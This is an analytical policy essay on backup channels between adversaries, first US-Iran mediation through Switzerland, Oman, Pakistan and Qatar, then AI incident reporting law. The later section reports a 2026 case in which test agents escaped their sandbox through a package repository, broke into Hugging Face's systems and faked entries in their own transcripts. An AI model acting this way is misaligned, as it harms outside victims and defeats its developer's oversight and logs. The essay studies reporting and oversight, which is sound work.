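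A second host that also got through half the time would raise the total to 92 percent if the two hosts failed independently, but they may not. A government that refuses to accept its enemy's messages through any intermediary shuts out both hosts, and a war can reach two neighbouring hosts in the same week, as Iran's war with the United States and Israel did in 2026.

### Messages through Switzerland and Oman

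The United States broke off relations with Iran in April 1980, and Switzerland has represented American interests in Tehran since that May. The embassy of a protecting power, as a state in this role is called, looks after the citizens of the country it represents and can deliver messages. Sweden does the same for the United States in North Korea, although the North's pandemic border closure kept Swedish diplomats out of Pyongyang until September 2024.

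The Swiss foreign ministry says it can act as a go-between "provided that all those involved agree", according to The Straits Times' *Switzerland closes Tehran embassy but maintains ‘open line’ between US and Iran*. Either side can therefore stop messages from passing through Switzerland.

The channel's best-known use came in January 2020, after an American strike killed General Qassem Soleimani, who commanded the foreign operations of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Crisis Group's *The Urgent Need for a U.S.-Iran Hotline* (2020) reports that Washington quickly told Tehran through the Swiss which acts it would not tolerate, and that Iran confirmed receipt and replied. Iran then fired missiles at a base in Iraq that housed American troops. The Swiss embassy told Washington by encrypted fax that this was Iran's retaliation and would end there, according to a New York Times report relayed in Asia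 Business Daily's *US and Iran Reverse Crisis Through Secret Messages via Swiss Embassy*.

The fax may have mattered less than it seems, because Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, tweeted much the same thing that night, saying that Iran had "concluded proportionate measures" and did not want a war. Thirteen minutes later President Trump tweeted that all was well. Still, a public statement may be meant for an audience at home, so a private message with the same content gives the other side a reason to believe it.

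Oman has also carried messages. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, Trump warned Tehran through Oman that a strike was imminent and said he wanted to talk, Iranian officials told Reuters. Oman delivered the message, but Iran's immediate answer was that only the supreme leader could decide, according to The Week's *Iranian officials say Trump warned them about imminent strike*.

Crisis Group wanted a faster channel for the two navies in the Gulf, where Iranian speedboats came within ten yards of American warships in April 2020. The Swiss channel served diplomats, and the ships' radios left junior officers responsible for preventing a war. Crisis Group proposed that an American general phone an Omani general, who would phone a counterpart on Iran's General Staff over a separate line. It chose Oman because Oman managed shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, held exercises with both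 militaries and was trusted by both governments.

### The war of 2026

On 26 February 2026, American and Iranian delegations held a third round of indirect talks in Geneva, with Omani diplomats mediating. Two days later, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Al-Monitor's *US-Iran diplomatic channel remains open, Switzerland says* (2026) reported that on 2 March the Swiss foreign ministry said its US-Iran channel was active and "operates in both directions".

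The Swiss ambassador and the last five Swiss staff left Tehran by road on 11 March. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs said that it would keep the line open and that its mandate did not depend on location (*The FDFA temporarily closes its embassy in Iran*, 2026). Four staff returned in late April, and the Swiss government said the channel had stayed open throughout (*Swiss embassy in Tehran to gradually reopen*, 2026). Daniel Moeckli, a security scholar in Zurich, said that nobody outside could tell how much the two sides used it and that it may have lost some of its earlier importance (Swissinfo, *As Middle East conflict rages, Swiss tradition of uniting adversaries is changing*, 2026).

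Iran was firing on Oman and Qatar, the two states that had arranged earlier talks, and Qatar refused to mediate while under attack. Pakistan, which borders Iran and had good relations with both Tehran and Washington, took over as the main go-between (Ahmed, Sewell and colleagues, 2026, *Mediators worked through threats and strikes to broker the U.S.-Iran deal*). In late March, Pakistan, Türkiye and Egypt appeared to have helped secure a five-day pause in American plans to strike Iranian power plants, according to Dawn's *Pakistan in the limelight as US, Iran ‘open backchannel’*.

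The clearest test came on 7 April, when Trump threatened at 8:06 a.m. that "a whole civilization will die tonight" unless Iran made a deal within 12 hours. Less than half an hour later, Iranian officials told Egypt that Tehran had cut off direct contact with the American negotiators, according to Arab officials quoted in a newspaper report carried by To Vima. Shortly after 3 p.m. Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, publicly proposed a two-week ceasefire. Trump accepted at 6:32 p.m., less than ninety minutes before his deadline. The direct contacts had all failed at once that morning, but states outside the dispute could still talk to both sides. Trump may have been looking for a way out in any case, as several European officials had expected.

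In mid-May, after Iran's strikes on Qatar had stopped, both sides asked Qatar to help break the deadlock. On 11 June a new exchange of strikes stranded a plane carrying Qatari mediators on the runway in Tehran. Qatar's emir phoned Trump and urged him to hold off, and Trump cancelled the next strikes. Three days later, after Israel struck Beirut, the mediators persuaded Iran not to retaliate. Ahmed and colleagues rely here on a diplomat briefed on the talks and on Pakistani and regional officials, who had reason to emphasize the mediators' role. Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum on 17 June.

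On 22 June the mediators announced that the two sides would set up a communication line "to avoid incidents" in the Strait of Hormuz, according to Michigan Public's *U.S. and Iran agree to 'roadmap' for final deal, mediators say* (2026). On 25 June a drone hit a commercial ship, the *Ever Lovely*, and American bombing resumed, according to Outlook India's *Iran, Oman Hold Talks to Reopen Strait of Hormuz* (2026). On 27 June an Iranian security source confirmed that the line existed but called it political, not military, according to Press TV's *Iran-US communication line in Hormuz political, not military; transit rules unchanged* (2026). If the source was right, the line did not connect the officers whose forces were meeting in the strait.

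The hosts kept working after the memorandum had ended and the new line had lost its purpose. In late July Trump declined to order a fourteenth night of air strikes after an Omani delegation reached Tehran. Iran's foreign ministry said that month that messages were still passing through Pakistan and Qatar although formal talks had stopped, according to *Iran-US Messages Continue Via Pakistan, Qatar Mediators* (2026). By late November Iran's ambassador to Pakistan said the exchange had slowed but was continuing, according to TRT Haber's *İran'ın Pakistan Büyükelçisi, ABD ile aracılar üzerinden yapılan mesaj alışverişinin yavaşladığını söyledi*. In early December Pakistan and Qatar were seeking a quick deal, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.

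These hosts delivered a far larger share of messages than the 50 percent in the illustration, but they had less success stopping the war. Fighting restarted within days of the deal they had brokered.

### Retired officers and personal contacts

Governments can also communicate through people who hold no office, in what diplomats call Track 2 contacts. The U.S.-China Military-to-Military Initiative, formerly the Sanya Dialogue, brings together retired four-star generals and admirals from both countries. A government that has suspended official contact can let these meetings continue without conceding anything.

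According to Freeman and McFarland, unofficial dialogues helped General Milley's call to reassure his Chinese counterpart succeed in autumn 2020. Chinese participants could admit to fear in these private talks, which a ministry would be unlikely to do on a hotline, but only a serving officer could give credible reassurance.

Freeman and McFarland give only one case, and they have a stake in the argument because both worked at the US Institute of Peace, one of the institutions whose loss they regret. Their complaint still shows that a backup that depends on one government's budget can disappear without the rival doing anything. Congress funded both the institute and the Wilson Center, another Washington research body with access to officials. The institute has since closed, and the Wilson Center is much reduced.

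Serving officials who know their counterparts can communicate quickly in a crisis. When a president makes a threat in public, a mid-level official can explain to a colleague abroad what it covers. In 2016 Iran's Revolutionary Guard detained ten American sailors whose boats had drifted into Iranian waters. John Kerry, the US secretary of state, had spent years negotiating with Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, over the country's nuclear programme, and spoke to him by phone within 30 minutes of hearing the news. Crisis Group reports that they spoke at least five times in about ten hours. Iran released the crew the next morning.

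That link depended on two people and a period of better relations. Washington left the nuclear deal in 2018 and blacklisted Zarif in 2019. A successor to the link appeared in January 2026, when Iran's foreign minister texted Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, that Iran had halted about 800 executions. Trump put off a decision on striking Iran, according to Ynet's *Advisers were certain Trump would approve an Iran strike*. But one order can easily stop direct contacts, as Tehran showed on 7 April. Unlike the host, they belong with the lines in the illustration that fail together.

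### CATALINK

The backups so far depend on particular people or governments. CATALINK, proposed by the Institute for Security and Technology, would give the leaders of all nuclear-armed states a shared text network for use when other links have failed. It grew out of the Nautilus Institute's workshop report *Last Chance* (2020), and its designers mean it to supplement existing hotlines.

A leader or senior official would type a message on the Puck, a simple device used only for this. A component called the Broker would choose a route and pass the message to a network called ROCCS, which would carry it to the recipient's Puck. The design uses a mesh with many possible paths, so losing one relay would not cut anyone off. In *About CATALINK*, the Institute for Security and Technology expects delivery within minutes. All the software would be open source, so each government could check the code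 before trusting it.

A shared network also needs fewer connections than separate hotlines. Nine states have nuclear weapons, so linking every pair separately would take 36 hotlines. According to the European Leadership Network's *ELN Policy Fellow Sahil Shah co-authored an op-ed in Foreign Policy magazine*, nearly a dozen links exist, and some nuclear-armed states have none with each other. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The CATALINK Brief* (2026) adds that a nuclear crisis would probably involve several of these states at once, and two-party lines cannot put them in one conversation.

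CATALINK is still a design, and no nuclear-armed state is known to have adopted it. Its supporters wrote some years ago that it had "gone beyond the conceptual stage" and was ready for the nuclear-armed states to evaluate, but the Institute for Security and Technology still called it a blueprint in February 2026. The institute says the Swiss and German governments are supporting the work through 2027.

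Deciding who would run the network is harder. Each government could own its Puck, but whoever maintains the relays and approves software updates could gain the power to close the channel. A group of neutral states could do this work, or every member could run some of the relays so that no member could stop the rest. Open code avoids the kind of dependence Ukraine has on SpaceX, but a single flaw in the shared software could still cut off every member.

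CATALINK mainly protects against physical damage. A nuclear war could destroy cables, ground stations and satellites together, so ordinary spare lines could fail along with the main line when they were needed most. A hardened mesh would help with that but would do little about a leader who does not want to reply. Leaving the network would cut a government off from eight others instead of one, which discourages leaving, but a government could stay connected and ignore a single sender.

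### Objections to relying on a go-between

Relaying a message through a host takes time because it has to reach the host, then the other capital, then someone who can act on it, and the answer has to come back the same way. That is too slow for two ships about to collide, which need radio signals, but the delay matters less in the hours after an incident. Sharif's proposal took about three and a half hours to win Trump's agreement, while Kerry and Zarif needed ten hours even though they could phone each other directly.

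A relay can also change the message. Crisis Group warns of a "telephone game", especially if the officers at each end differ in rank, and says local commanders may withhold information from the other side. In April 2026 Pakistani mediators struggled to get both sides to understand the ceasefire the same way, including whether it limited Israel's operations in Lebanon, according to Welti (2026) in *Switzerland's former ambassador to Iran*. Written messages in an agreed translation reduce this risk but do not remove it. Washington and Tehran later signed a single text and still read its terms on Hormuz very differently, the Israeli scholar Eytan Gilboa told The Media Line in *The Strait That Broke the Deal*.

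Each additional person who handles a message could leak it. Pakistan used a secure relay system and warned its staff that a leak could bring a life sentence. Keeping a meeting's location secret can matter as much. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Washington asked an Iraqi Kurdish leader in 2026 to host secret talks in Erbil. The Iranians feared that Israeli agents would kill their negotiators there or on the way, and the meeting never took place.

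Third-party hosts have their own interests. Welti points out that Pakistan bombed Iranian territory in January 2024, killing at least nine people, and had helped the Afghan Taliban against American troops, so both Iran and the United States had reason to distrust it. Welti was arguing for a larger Swiss role, so the article is itself a small example of hosts' self-interest. But a host's interest can also be useful. Qatar's emir had good reason to want the missiles to stop and could press Trump in a way that a neutral messenger would not.

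A host that depends on one side is a bigger problem, because that side can close the backup too. Qatar houses the largest American base in the Middle East, and Iran attacked that base. Switzerland has felt pressure from Washington. In 2020 the Swiss set up a payment system for selling food and medicine to Iran, but companies had to submit contracts for American approval, and many banks refused any Iranian business for fear of fines. The system processed only six deals, Swissinfo reports. Tehran may also have doubts about Switzerland, which joined the European Union's sanctions on Russia in 2022. Using hosts that lean in different directions, as Pakistan and Qatar do, lowers the chance of losing both for the same reason.

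The last objection is that a backup gives governments an excuse to leave the main line closed. Gerhard Pfister, a Swiss member of parliament, went further in March 2026 and said that Swiss mediation had helped to stabilise a "murderous" regime. The earlier comparison of losses and gains supports the milder objection. In a crisis with a large penalty, the controlling side lost 25 units of safety and 20 in reprisals by closing a line, which outweighed its gain of 40. If a host could do half the line's work, the controlling side would lose only 12.5 units of safety and the same 20 in reprisals, so it would close the line.

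That would have to happen often before the host did more harm than good. In the illustration, two lines without a host deliver a message 69 percent of the time. With a host, the chance of a closure would have to double, from 30 percent to about 61 percent, before delivery fell to that level. Washington and Tehran have had no embassies in each other's capitals since 1980, which fits the objection, but their hostility explains it at least as well. In 2011 the Revolutionary Guard reportedly helped defeat an American proposal for a military hotline, partly because it feared that a hotline would make the American presence in the Gulf look legitimate. The two governments needed mediators to agree to a line in June 2026.

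## Incident reports that depend on the AI developer

Switzerland and Pakistan could carry messages between Washington and Tehran because the American and Iranian governments already knew they were in a crisis. When an AI system does something dangerous on a company's computers, the company may be the only party that knows. The event is an AI incident if the system's malfunction, misuse, theft or unexpected behaviour causes or threatens serious harm. Governments usually depend on the developer, the company that built the system, to notify them, so the developer is the controlling side.

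In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs since late May, but no public record shows that they told any government before Hugging Face had stopped the attack. California's reporting law did not require them to.

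### What only the developer can see

An AI developer can close its reporting channel by not reporting an incident, because outsiders won't ask about an event they haven't heard of. To them, a company that hides an incident looks the same as one that has had none. By contrast, when a defence ministry closes a hotline by refusing a call, the caller knows about the refusal.

Suppose an agent escapes its test environment. A monitoring tool has to flag the activity, and an engineer on call has to recognise it as more than a software fault. Someone must then connect it with other alerts and with any damage outside the company. Lawyers check whether it meets the legal definition of a reportable incident. The company files a report only after these steps, and the report has to reach an official who understands it and has the power to act. Every step before the filing happens inside the developer,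 which also holds the logs and the model that anyone would need to check its account.

Incidents can get lost along this path even if no one hides them. If staff pass on 90 percent of serious incidents at each of the four internal steps, about a third never leave the company (1 − 0.9⁴ = 34 percent).

A developer may also prefer not to report an incident. A report can lead to lawsuits, bad publicity and delays to a new model, while much of the harm that a quick warning would prevent may fall on someone else, as it did on Hugging Face. The earlier comparison of gains and losses counts only the controlling side's own losses, so a developer has little selfish reason to report unless it would be penalized for staying silent.

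### Reporting routes in December 2026

| Route | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Largest penalty | What the developer may keep back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and UK testing agreements | None published | None published | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation; UK AI Security Institute | None | Anything |
| California's SB 53 | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model's dangerous deception of its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, any suitable authority | $1 million per violation | Logs, transcripts and the model |
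| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Close to California's | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Logs, transcripts and the model |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Serious harm to people, critical infrastructure, basic rights, property or the environment | 2 to 15 days under the code | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Little, if the Commission demands it |

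The two government institutes test models with the developers' consent. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic, another leading developer, agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. Public descriptions of these agreements cover testing and research but don't include a duty to report incidents. Testers can still find incidents themselves, and the UK institute has published a report on unsanctioned behaviour by another company's agents during cyber testing. But developers decide which models the testers receive, and may not share a prototype that never leaves their own network.

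California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Most of its definition of a "critical safety incident" concerns harm that has already happened, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It covers deaths or injuries that result when a developer loses control of a model or an intruder gets at its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also covers catastrophic harm, on the scale of more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in property damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe, unless the deception occurs during an evaluation designed to provoke it.

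The report can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer may send corrections later but doesn't have to. Members of the public can report incidents through the same confidential portal, linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but few outsiders would know enough to do so. The law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It encourages but doesn't require the developers of such models to report incidents with their smaller ones.

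*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists laws in New York and Illinois among those that SB 53 inspired. New York shortened the reporting deadline to 72 hours, but the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A company that takes three weeks to determine this could still file on time.

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models. Its signatories must file a first report within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) finds that nearly every category in the Act itself requires harm to have occurred. One category, the infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights, would be hard for an engineer to recognise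 in a log. The Act gives the Commission powers that California's emergency office lacks, such as demanding documents and access to the model. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

The penalties differ more than the deadlines do. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would save $20 million in legal costs and lost business by not reporting an incident. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which would not deter the developer even if the state were certain to find out, unless the developer cared about more than money. The EU's maximum would be $300 million, which would deter it if the chance of discovery were above one in 15. This example is invented and doesn't show what a court would actually impose.

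### Who told whom about Hugging Face

OpenAI published a detailed technical report on the break-in. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran them in an isolated environment with an internal repository of software packages, called Artifactory. The agents used Artifactory as a message board and a route to the internet.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | Whom they told |
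|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Nobody outside OpenAI, as far as the public record shows |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents probing the research network | OpenAI's on-call staff, who advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had administrator control of Artifactory | JFrog, its maker, on 6 July |
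| 16 July | Hugging Face had found and stopped an intrusion by AI agents | The public |
| 17 July | OpenAI learned of Hugging Face's announcement | Hugging Face, which it asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI's responders |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and connected its agents to the attack | Hugging Face the same day, the public on 21 July |

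The warnings in May and June did not leave OpenAI. The company writes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or did not understand its significance. Staff treated the events of 5 July as a security flaw in one product. They repaired the server, told its maker and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents had reached the internet again, and from 11 to 13 July they were inside Hugging Face's production systems.

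On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, not yet knowing that its own agents were responsible for the break-in. The alert two days later came from the agents' separate attack on OpenAI systems that had played no part in the break-in. If the agents had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have taken longer to work out what had happened.

OpenAI had the agents' files. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by an autonomous agent system that the company could not yet identify. The two companies combined their evidence on 20 July, when Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the stolen credentials OpenAI had found. It also told OpenAI that the address of OpenAI's storehouse had appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.

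The FBI knew of the attack before OpenAI noticed its own part in it, according to Paganini's (2026) summary of *Reuters* reporting. An OpenAI spokesperson later told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. The statement, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* relays it, does not name the authorities or give a date. The first warning to any government may well have come from the victim's side.

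### Why the law did not apply

A deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had died, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

It is less clear whether the clause on deception applied. KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to provoke deception of the developer, whereas ExploitGym measures hacking. The agents got around OpenAI's network controls, and some practised faking entries in their own transcripts. A regulator could have argued that this was reportable. But the clause also requires a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and the developer is the first to decide whether that condition is met.

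A shorter deadline would have mattered only if the reporting period had started early enough. The table shows when a report would have been due.

| Clock starts | 24 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June, first security alert | 28 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July, administrator control found | 6 July | 8 July | 20 July |
| 20 July, link to Hugging Face found | 21 July | 23 July | 4 August |

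The agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. A 24-hour or 72-hour rule would have required a report before then if either of the earlier alerts had counted as a reportable incident. California's 15-day deadline would have been too late, even counted from 27 June. If only confirmed harm had counted, no deadline could have produced a warning in time. The threshold for reporting therefore mattered more than the length of the deadline.

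An early report would not have guaranteed that anyone stopped the test, and SB 53 gave the state no power to halt one. An official could still have asked why OpenAI was restarting cyber tests two days after finding that agents had taken over a server. Hugging Face could have watched for misuse of its users' credentials if someone had warned it, but until the agents turned to Hugging Face, nobody had a particular reason to warn that company over any other.

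### What OpenAI let investigators see

OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits.

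The investigators received more than a report under SB 53 would contain. OpenAI gave them roughly 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. They questioned nine of the company's researchers in some depth. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and supplied more.

The added access let the investigators correct a mistake. On the first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts and thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' large projects. On the third, they learned that it was the name of an agent that coordinated much of the work. If they had left after the first visit, they would have published the mistake.

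But OpenAI set the limits of the investigation, which covered only 26 June to 13 July. That left out the warnings in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The researchers agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes, so their remit excluded the most important question about notification, which is what OpenAI's staff knew and when. They could not run the internal model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had also made unavailable to its own researchers. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation would need the ability to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

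OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. It also admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders affected some decisions about wording and redaction. This openness is a reason to trust the account, but an inspector with a legal right of entry would not have had to make such choices.

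Even full access to the logs would not have guaranteed that they were accurate. More than 7 percent of the transcripts contained actions that agents had deliberately faked, though METR found only small tests of the method. On 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the messages, agents also gained administrator access to the system that held the message board. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered the record but cannot rule it out. A developer could guard against tampering by continuously copying its logs to storage that no agent can write to, or to an outside custodian. An outside copy would also make it harder for the developer to lose or edit records.

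### What changed afterwards

OpenAI's main changes are to the first steps of the path, inside the company. It is extending automated monitoring of its models' reasoning to more training runs and tests, and aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. The people paged are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI believes this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

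OpenAI is also writing a protocol that ranks misbehaviour by severity and specifies who may stop a test. It will cover telling affected parties "where appropriate", but the outline includes no deadline for this and nothing about telling a government. A duty officer at OpenAI now has better information and more authority, but still has no designated contact outside the company.

Anthropic and Meta also reported similar escapes within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. They may have found these by searching their logs after OpenAI's announcement, or they may have known already. Voluntary disclosure remained incomplete. Mission Local recounts that Reuters later tied OpenAI to a previously undisclosed May incident in which agents had hijacked a German website.

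California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face hack. He called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He argues in his complaint that the true extent of the company's violations is unknown because it lacks transparency, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major developer had found.

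Two days later Governor Gavin Newsom published proposals to widen incident reporting, require independent testing at every stage of development, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen SB 53. None of these changes has become law. The shutdown power matters most for the last step of the path, because the path would then end with an official who could act.

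### Proposed incident systems

In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Alejandro Ortega (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a powerful model. This is a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat, with evidence for each claim. Any event that weakens one of those claims would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering it. The agency could coordinate containment, examine the system and its documents, and require other developers to fix the same weakness.

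This definition takes much of the judgement about harm away from the developer. If OpenAI had claimed in writing that its test agents could not reach the internet, the unauthorised access in late May would have contradicted the claim, and a report would have been due more than six weeks before the breach. But Ortega's proposal covers only publicly released models, and an internal prototype did most of the damage at Hugging Face. He notes that companies could write such cases for internal use too.

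Ortega borrows the notice period from existing rules for dangerous industries, including civilian nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a plant operator to report a declared emergency within one hour. The limit is four or eight hours for less urgent events and 24 hours for some radiation exposures. Operators call a centre that the commission staffs around the clock, and must keep the line open if the commission asks. They don't need to know the cause before calling.

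A reporting system for AI would need a duty officer at each developer who may call without waiting for lawyers, and one at the agency who can understand the report. SB 53 does not require either side to name such a person. Its 24-hour rule leaves the developer to find an "appropriate" authority, which could mean searching for a phone number during an emergency. A separate weakness is that the agency might not answer or act.

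The nuclear model fits AI imperfectly. Engineers know a reactor's normal instrument readings, and the commission keeps its own inspectors at the plants. An AI developer may not know for days whether an agent's odd behaviour is serious, and no inspector is there to notice if the developer doesn't report it.

Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for deciding whether to escalate a report for international coordination, alert others, or discard it. Help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of a model's weights, or loss of the developer's control triggers escalation even if no one has confirmed harm. They took this rule from the World Health Organization, which requires countries to report any case of smallpox. They also group incidents that share a cause, as EU rules for banks do with computer failures, so that several minor events can count together as a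 serious one.

Grouping these incidents would have helped at OpenAI. Agents tried to misuse the same package repository on 8 May, had used it to reach the internet by 26 May, and had taken control of it by late June. Each event looked manageable to the people who saw it, but together they showed that agents were getting steadily better at escaping.

Gomez and colleagues applied their criteria to ten incidents and classified five as escalate, two as alert and three as discard. The discarded cases included an alleged plot to use the poison ricin and a failure to pass on a credible warning, both of which an official might well want to hear about. Because the researchers chose the incidents themselves, the exercise also cannot show how many false alarms the criteria would raise among a developer's daily logs.

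A broad trigger would bring in more reports, but perhaps not too many. A developer with 80 reportable incidents a year would send an agency fewer than two reports a week. Ortega's definition could produce far more, because small events can weaken a claim. The work would stay manageable if developers sent a short first notice and gave details only for the cases the agency selects.

### Legal duties and voluntary trust

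Mandatory reporting would put a company that discloses its mistakes at less of a disadvantage to its rivals, because every developer would have to file the same notice. OpenAI published a timeline of its own mistakes and now faces a lawsuit. Its rivals could read the complaint and conclude that openness gives prosecutors material to use.

Trust can lead a company to share much richer information voluntarily. No law required OpenAI to give outsiders 1,300 transcripts, and a company that expected all of them to end up in court might have shared fewer. METR is cautious about discouraging other companies for the same reason.

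Even if OpenAI had said nothing, however, someone would probably have traced the attack, because Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and had the address of OpenAI's storehouse in its records. Voluntary disclosure is easier to rely on when an outside victim holds part of the evidence. When an agent attacks only its developer's network, the only witnesses are the developer's employees, whom SB 53 protects if they speak up.

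Critics of legal reporting duties object that companies will share only the required minimum. They expect lawyers to fill in California's four items and advise against adding anything. This is plausible, particularly because the attorney general, who enforces the law, can also see the reports. The Hugging Face case is weak evidence against it. SB 53 was in force and did not require OpenAI to disclose anything, but OpenAI still published a good deal. However, it was under public pressure, which most incidents will never attract.

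Lawmakers can reduce the problem by requiring reports in two stages. The developer would send a few facts within 24 hours of a listed event, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission, whether or not anyone was harmed. The agency could then demand logs and interviews for the cases it wanted to pursue. The government would hear about events quickly, and the developer would no longer decide how much the government eventually learns.

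California could also penalize a company more heavily for failing to report an incident than for the incident itself. International aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame, which gives pilots less reason to hide them. California could similarly bar the attorney general from using a prompt report as evidence against the company that sent it, while still allowing courts to examine the underlying logs. The state would lose an easy source of evidence, and a careless developer might escape some blame by reporting quickly. But a company with an embarrassing incident would gain more from reporting it than from waiting to see whether anyone found out.

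## Incident channels that depend on the government

A developer that wants to report an incident needs an office to receive the report and some assurance that the report won't be used against it. Governments supply both, and can withdraw them by letting a law lapse, cutting the staff who read reports, ending a contract or a security clearance, or using a report to sue the company that sent it. Nearly all of these have happened in the United States since 2025.

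### A sharing law with an expiry date

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies voluntarily share technical warnings about hacking, such as the address of a malicious website, with the government and each other. Companies must first remove personal information unrelated to the threat. Congress set the law to expire after ten years, and it lapsed on 30 September 2025.

Companies could still share warnings after that date, as Inside Privacy (2025) pointed out, but they did so at their own legal risk. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) set out what they had lost:

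- permission to monitor their networks and share warnings even where another federal, state or local law forbade it
- immunity from lawsuits over that monitoring and sharing
- an exemption from antitrust law, which matters when competitors exchange information
- for warnings sent to the federal government, secrecy under freedom-of-information law, protection for trade secrets and legal privilege, and a ban on regulators using the warnings in enforcement

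Warnings that companies had shared before the lapse stayed protected.

The first of these losses was more serious in 2025 than it would have been in 2015, because in those ten years 22 states had passed broad privacy laws under which an internet address can count as personal data. Most of these laws allow disclosures that help stop an attack, but California's exception covers only disclosures to law enforcement. The firm told companies to consider suspending any sharing that might break one of these laws.

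The lapse could also slow new arrangements. Ari Schwartz of the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, told a conference that private groups used to spend months, sometimes years, debating antitrust and privacy terms before they could share anything. After 2015 they mostly finished in days, Inside Cybersecurity reported.

Congress has since revived the law twice and extended it once before it could lapse again, each time for less than a year. The dates of the lapses come from Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

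| Period | Legal protection | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force | The ten-year term ended |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | None | Congress extended the law to 30 January |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force | The extension ran out |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | None | Congress extended the law to 30 September |
| 3 February 2026 to the present | In force | A September funding act moved the expiry to 11 December |

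Hardly anyone in Washington opposes the law. The White House and senators of both parties want to renew it for ten years without other changes. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked that renewal. He wants a long renewal to ban officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses Paul of confusing the law with the federal cybersecurity agency, which is also called CISA.

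Paul is bargaining much as Russia did over grain, by attaching his own demand to something many others need. The short extensions help him by creating more expiry dates. The law had one in its first ten years and has had three more in the 14 months since.

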